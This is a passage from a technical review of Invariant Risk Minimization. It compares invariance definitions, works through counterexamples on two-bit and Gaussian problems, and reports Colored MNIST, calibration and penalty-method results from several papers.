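The difference X1 − X2 removes δ, and the predictor f = (X1 − X2)/3 has a squared error of 2/3 in every training environment, against 1 for always predicting zero. It is calibrated, and its risk, its average for each label and its joint distribution with the label are all stable, so it passes every test described so far. If X1 is replaced by pure noise and X2 is left unchanged, the difference no longer removes δ or carries information about Y, and the squared error rises to 1 + (2 + δ²)/9. Every invariant subset gives the zero predictor, whose error stays at 1.

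This safety requires giving up the gain the learned function would have offered if X1 and X2 had kept shifting together. Kühne and colleagues accept that learned functions can be preferable when the possible interventions belong to a known, restricted class. Subset methods also cannot guarantee stability in new environments if they must find the subset from training data, even with unlimited examples.

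Their third reason is that a list of variables is more practical than an opaque function of all inputs. The list is easier to audit, which matters in lending or medicine. Whoever uses the predictor has to measure only the listed variables, and people can see which of their actions would affect the prediction.

The paper tests the approach in a light tunnel, a physical device with colored light sources and sensors at three positions. The task is to predict a binary label derived from the first infrared sensor, while an opponent can manipulate the sensors at the third position. The published causal graph suggests using only the light source settings, but statistical tests contradicted this graph, possibly because background light affects all the sensors. A search over subsets in three training environments selected the light settings and the two sensors at the second position. The resulting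 predictor had a lower error than the one based on the published graph. When the opponent had a wide choice of interventions, the predictor that used all the sensors did worst.

The approach depends on the inputs being meaningful variables. In the light tunnel, each input is a setting or a measurement with its own causal role. In a photograph, the cow can appear anywhere, so no fixed subset of pixels contains the cow but not the pasture. Kamath and colleagues note that causal assumptions might still hold for the hidden variables behind the image. Recovering those variables requires a learned representation, which brings back the problem that using subsets was meant to avoid.

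Kühne and colleagues define invariance by comparing whole distributions, so even the true cause, X1, does not count as invariant in the Gaussian example. They exclude this case by assuming that no intervention acts on Y.

### Invariance as a principle

Lopez-Paz separates IRM from the idea behind it, which he calls the "Invariance Principle": "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations". He presents IRM as one way to phrase this principle, with the optimal classifier as the answer that must match. On this view, a counterexample to linear exact IRM counts against one formalization of the principle. He attributes the limited evidence for IRM partly to its two-level optimization problem, which is hard to solve and led to approximations such as IRMv1, and partly to labels that carry only a few bits of information per example.

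This is a fair reply to the failure at α = 0.1, which disappears when the classifier is unrestricted. It is a less convincing defense of the principle as a guide to method, because the principle leaves open which answer should match. Lopez-Paz illustrates it with the Gaussian example, where regression on the cause X1 is the invariant choice because its coefficient does not depend on the environment. But if the answer that must match is the size of the error, the invariant choice is X2. If it is the average prediction for each label, every linear predictor qualifies, while none does if it is the joint distribution with the label. Choosing to match coefficients rather than error sizes requires knowledge of how the environments differ.

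Lopez-Paz sees a similar gap in how situations are chosen. He draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick to argue that nobody can know in advance which changes a true statement should withstand, and that science revises its list of facts and its list of relevant changes together. He also treats invariance as a matter of degree, which fits the examples in which a predictor passes in every training environment but fails in a new one.

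He then proposes applying the principle to language models by asking the same question in different contexts and keeping what the answers have in common. The reasoning in a long answer may show what the answer relies on, which a single class label cannot. He offers this as a sketch, without experiments, and warns that varying one model's context cannot expose errors found throughout its training corpus.

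### The conditions in order of strength

Lopez-Paz suggests ordering invariances by the sets of changes they withstand. We can also order the definitions by how much they require to stay the same across a fixed set of environments. The table assumes square loss, an unrestricted classifier for simultaneous optimality, and environments that share feature values.

| Does the first imply the second? | Answer | Proof or counterexample |
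|---|---|---|
| Stable joint distribution → conditional invariance | Yes | The joint distribution determines the conditional one |
| Conditional invariance → stable joint distribution | No | X2 in the θ example |
| Invariant subset → conditional invariance | Yes | The subset is itself a representation |
| Conditional invariance → invariant subset | No | X1 − X2, where the label depends on neither input in a stable way |
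| Conditional invariance → mean invariance | Yes | The distribution determines the mean |
| Mean invariance → conditional invariance | No | X1 in the Gaussian example |
| Mean invariance ↔ simultaneous optimality | Yes, both ways | The best prediction is the expected label |
| Simultaneous optimality → linear condition | Yes | If E[Y \| f(X)] = f(X), then E[f(X)·(f(X) − Y)] = 0 |
| Linear condition → simultaneous optimality | No | f₁ |
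| Stable joint distribution → equal risk and MRI | Yes | Both depend only on the joint distribution |
| Mean invariance → equal risk | No | X1 in the Gaussian example |
| Equal risk → mean invariance | No | 0.4·X1 + 0.4·X1·X2 at α = 0.1 |
| Mean invariance → MRI | No | X1 when only its variance changes |
| MRI → mean invariance | No | X2 in the Gaussian example |

In the last row, E[X2 | Y] is always Y, but E[Y | X2] is 0.952·X2 at σ² = 10 and 0.976·X2 at σ² = 20.

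Five of the definitions in the table form a chain in which each implies the next: a stable joint distribution, conditional invariance, mean invariance, simultaneous optimality and the linear condition. When the label is ±1, conditional and mean invariance are equivalent. A stable joint distribution also implies equal risk and MRI, but these two have no place in the rest of the chain, so neither is simply a stricter or looser version of IRM.

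Equal risk and MRI-v1 are more closely related than they appear. If f satisfies the linear condition, E[f(X)²] equals E[f(X)·Y], and its risk under half the squared error becomes

½·(E[Y²] − E[f(X)·Y]).

For a label of ±1, E[Y²] is always 1, so adding equal risk to the linear condition leaves the same feasible predictors as adding a stable E[f(X)·Y]. With numerical labels, the two requirements can differ. For example, if Y is X1 plus noise of variance 1, and the variance of X1 rises from 1 in one environment to 4 in the other, the predictor X1 satisfies the linear condition and has a risk of ½ in both. It meets the equal-risk requirement but fails MRI-v1, because E[X1·Y] also rises from 1 to 4.

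## Finite samples and trained networks

The counterexamples so far assume exact risks and perfect optimization. In practice, we have only a sample from each environment and train the network by gradient descent. Sampling noise disrupts the exact condition much more than it disrupts the penalty in IRMv1. In trained networks, the false solution at α = 0.1 is harder to see than the population results suggest, partly because training adds its own errors.

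### Exact equality does not survive sampling

In the two-bit family with α = 0.25, an estimate of α from 7,500 examples is typically off by about 0.005. The average label given X1 therefore differs slightly between training samples, and X1 fails the exact condition however small the difference is.

Kamath and colleagues imitated this noise by shifting the parameters of three training environments from (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3) to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302). Exact IRM and linear exact IRM both find the stable predictor, 0.5·X1, in the original environments, but linear exact IRM returns the zero predictor after the shift.

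The linear condition gives one equation per environment, and an odd predictor has only two weights. Three such equations have a common nonzero solution in the original environments because α is the same in all of them. When α varies between environments, the only common solution is zero. Predictors that are not odd have two more free values, but the equations still have no other solution.

With only the shifted environments at β = 0.105 and β = 0.195, there are as many equations as weights, and the only nonzero odd solution left is 0.40·X1 − 0.08·X2. An error of 0.005 in α therefore puts a weight of −0.08 on the spurious bit.

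Exact IRM also returns zero in the three shifted environments, where both labels are still equally common. In real samples, the label frequencies also differ slightly between environments, which rules out even a constant predictor, so exact IRM will almost always have no feasible solution.

Applied literally to samples, the exact condition is too strict for two-bit inputs but too weak for photographs. If no photograph occurs twice, the samples have no inputs in common, and a network that memorizes every training label satisfies the exact condition with zero training risk. Under square loss, it also satisfies the linear condition because all its training errors are zero.

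### A finite penalty weight or a tolerance

IRMv1 can tolerate sampling noise if its penalty weight λ is not too large. In the shifted environments, the squared slopes of 0.5·X1 sum to only 0.000051, and its summed training risk is 0.374 lower than that of the zero predictor. The zero predictor therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ is above about 7,300. But λ must also be large enough to discourage the use of color. In the original environments, 0.5·X1 has a lower objective than the ERM solution once λ exceeds about 41, and λ must be several times larger for the minimizer to be close to 0.5·X1.

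As Kamath and colleagues raised λ, IRMv1 at first gave similar solutions in the original and shifted environments, but then the solution for the shifted environments dropped abruptly to zero.

More data raises the upper limit on λ. The squared slope of the stable predictor shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, so a hundred times as much data allows a λ about a hundred times as large. Kamath and colleagues suggest that if λ grows with the sample size at a suitable rate, IRMv1 may approach the population solution of linear exact IRM. But when α = 0.1 and the training environments are β = 0.2 and 0.25, that solution is f₁, so IRMv1 would approach a false predictor even if λ grew at the right rate.

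Another option is to keep the constraint but let the classifier's risk exceed the lowest achievable risk by up to a small fixed amount ε in every training environment. In the shifted environments, an ε of 0.00005 is enough to make 0.5·X1 feasible. At about 0.0026, a spurious predictor also becomes feasible. It outputs 0.84 times X1 when the two bits agree and zero when they disagree. Its training risk is lower than that of 0.5·X1, so solving the relaxed problem would select it. ε therefore has to be larger than the sampling noise but smaller than the real differences between environments, and a user can estimate only the noise in advance.

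Ahuja and colleagues bounded the number of examples that a relaxed version of linear exact IRM needs. Kamath and colleagues left open how to implement the relaxed condition with an unrestricted classifier.

### Colored MNIST at α = 0.1

To look for the false solution in trained networks, Kamath and colleagues ran ERM and IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, both in its original form and with the failing values α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 and 0.25. They started with the small fully connected network of Arjovsky and colleagues, which takes a 14 × 14 image with a red and a green channel. (The main text describes one hidden layer, the appendix two.)

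Each method was trained 100 times with different data splits and randomly drawn hyperparameters. For IRMv1, λ started at 1 and later jumped to a random value between 100 and a million. Drawing hyperparameters at random made the comparison fairer than the original one, which tuned them on test accuracy.

With square loss in the original setting, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, though higher than the predictor 0.5·X1 had. At α = 0.1, networks trained with the two methods had about the same test loss, whereas the population solutions predict that IRMv1 would do worse than ERM.

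Choosing a run by its training objective worked badly in both settings. In the original setting, the chosen IRMv1 network had a notably higher test loss than the zero predictor. At α = 0.1, the chosen networks for both methods did about as badly as the zero predictor.

The fully connected network mixes digit and color from its first layer, so Kamath and colleagues also tried a split network, which is closer to the two-bit problem. One branch reduces the grayscale image to a single number, another assigns a number to the color, and a layer of eight units combines them. They also ran experiments with color as the stable feature and the digit as the spurious one. This swap makes no difference in the two-bit problem, but it changed the networks' results. IRMv1 fell behind ERM most clearly in the split network with color as the stable feature. The failure was generally less visible under logistic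 loss, though again clearer when color was stable.

Misread digits may explain part of this pattern, because they act like extra noise in the stable bit. In experiments by Chen and colleagues at α = 0.1, a network that could not see color reached 86.5% test accuracy instead of the possible 90%, which matches a stable bit with α = 0.135. At that value, f₁ has a weight of 0.18 on the spurious bit, compared with 0.33 at α = 0.1, and f₁ no longer exists when α is above 0.146. Color is easy to read without error, so f₁ is not weakened in this way when color is stable. The explanation is only partial because the training objective depends on training images, which the network may misread less often.

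All these runs used IRMv1, so they support the theory about linear exact IRM only indirectly. They provide no evidence about exact IRM with an unrestricted classifier.

### Remedies on the failing setting

Chen and colleagues tested several methods on the original Colored MNIST and on a modified version based on the failing case. V-REx penalizes differences in risk, and IRMX combines that penalty with the IRMv1 penalty. Their own method, PAIR, uses the same objectives as IRMX, but instead of fixing the weights, it first trains with ERM alone and then adjusts the weights at every step to bring the losses towards a preset ratio. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs and, for PAIR, shows the best of three variants.

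| Method | Original (α = 0.25) | Modified (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMX | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Network that cannot see color | 72.2% | 86.5% |
| Best possible rule without color | 75% | 90% |

IRMv1 is more accurate than ERM in the modified setting, but this does not contradict the counterexample. The false solution f₁ and the population solution of ERM would both score 90% here, like the stable rule, provided the average training β is above 0.1. The networks' lower scores must therefore have other causes, such as limited data and imperfect training.

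V-REx achieves most of the improvement over IRMv1. Adding the IRMv1 penalty with fixed weights did not help, and PAIR's 0.8-point lead over V-REx is smaller than the variation between runs. This is expected from the two-bit problem, where exactly equal risk across environments is enough to select the stable predictor.

In a regression problem where Y = sin(X1) + 1 and a second input has no influence on Y, IRMv1 and V-REx failed to ignore the second input where the training environments overlapped, whereas PAIR almost succeeded.

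A user without test labels still has to decide which trained network to keep. When Chen and colleagues chose Colored MNIST networks by validation accuracy in the training environments, IRMv1 scored 9.9% and ERM 10.0% in the environment where the correlation between color and label is reversed. Including the penalties in the selection criterion raised IRMv1 to 24.2%, which is still far worse than guessing. On six datasets from the WILDS benchmark, where the changes between environments are more realistic, IRMv1 had the worst average rank of nine methods, while PAIR ranked first and ERM was in the middle.

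### Measuring calibration instead of accuracy

f₁ makes the right decisions with the wrong confidence, so a measure of calibration is better suited to detecting it. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. For f₁ at α = 0.1, this error is 1.5% at β = 0.2, 4.0% at β = 0.25 and 36.5% at β = 0.9, while accuracy is 90% at all three values. At β = 0.9, the ERM solution has a calibration error of 30%, and the stable rule has none.

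*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) compares the calibration of ERM and five IRM variants. Its Colored MNIST experiments use the original environments, where linear exact IRM works. IRMv1 and three variants built on its penalty had similar calibration in training and test, while ERM's calibration was much worse in the test environment. Raising λ improved IRMv1's test calibration. At α = 0.1, the population solutions approach f₁ for large λ, so raising λ should instead worsen test calibration.

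The ranking changed on three other image datasets, where the environments differ in rotation, artistic style or source. Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training at similar accuracies and measured how much the calibration error varied between environments. The average variance was 31.1 for IRMv1, the highest of the six methods, and 13.4 for ERM. It was 9.4 for IB-IRM, which adds a penalty on the variance of the learned features, and 9.2 for the game-based method from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. Yoshida and Naganuma favor IB-IRM, which had the lowest average variance on their two other measures.

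But equal calibration errors do not prove invariance. A network that is overconfident by five points in one environment and underconfident by five points in another has the same calibration error in both. Yoshida and Naganuma rule this out by assuming that networks are overconfident everywhere. That is often true, but f₁ is underconfident on some inputs and overconfident on others.

The game-based method is the only variant in this comparison without a linear classifier. It trains one classifier per environment and averages them. Its calibration on Colored MNIST was unstable and often poor in the test environment, possibly because each classifier overfits its own environment. Dropping the linear restriction is therefore not enough to make exact IRM work in practice.

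### Two methods from 2025

More recent work has also focused on improving the penalty. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) both propose new gradient penalties. Neither method solves the exact problem with a nonlinear classifier.

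Yoshida and Slavakis observe that a flexible network can satisfy the IRMv1 penalty just by fitting the training data. They prove that if the summed training risk is at most δ, the squared slope in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the slope can change. Low training risk therefore guarantees a small penalty whichever features the network uses, even if it simply memorizes the training labels.

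Their remedy extrapolates the penalty to imagined environments beyond the training range, as risk extrapolation does with the risk. To make this possible, they square each example's slope before averaging rather than after, so label noise contributes to the penalty. In the two-bit problem with α = 0.25 and half the squared error as the loss, 0.5·X1 has a penalty of 0.1875 in every environment, while the zero predictor has a penalty of zero. The new penalty is therefore further from the exact condition than IRMv1's.

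It still improved some results. On the original Colored MNIST environments, with a much larger network than in the earlier experiments, test accuracy rose from 64.7% for IRMv1 to 68.1% for the better of its two versions. The calibration error did not improve, and the tuning for this dataset used data from the test environment. In a linear regression problem with similar training environments, the error in the weights on the stable features fell by up to 72%.

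Wang and colleagues build on an interpretation of the IRM penalty as total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. They average the absolute size of the slope and square the result. They also make the penalty weight trainable, with one set of parameters trained to lower the overall objective and another to raise the penalty. They report better results than with a fixed weight in most of their experiments. But if the slope is taken at a multiplier of 1, as in IRMv1, a larger weight cannot remove f₁, because f₁ has zero slope in every environment of the two-bit family.

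Wang and colleagues also prove that their training procedure converges, but the guarantee is weak. It requires the k-th step to have length 1/kᵖ with p greater than 1. These lengths have a finite sum, so the parameters must converge whether or not they reach a solution. With p = 2, for example, each set of parameters can move a total distance of at most about 1.64.
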